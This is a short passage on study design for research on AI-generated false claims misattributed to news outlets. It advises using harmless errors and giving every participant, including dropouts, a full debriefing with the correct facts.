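People may also remember a false claim after they have forgotten the correction, so the researchers should choose errors that can't hurt anyone who acts on them. This rules out health, voting, money and the law. Misattribution does the most damage in those subjects, so the results would probably understate the harm from the worst errors.

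The full explanation at the end should give the right facts and state that an AI system produced the claim and the outlet never published it. Otherwise, participants may leave thinking worse of the outlet. People who drop out halfway should also receive the explanation, since they have read the false statement too.
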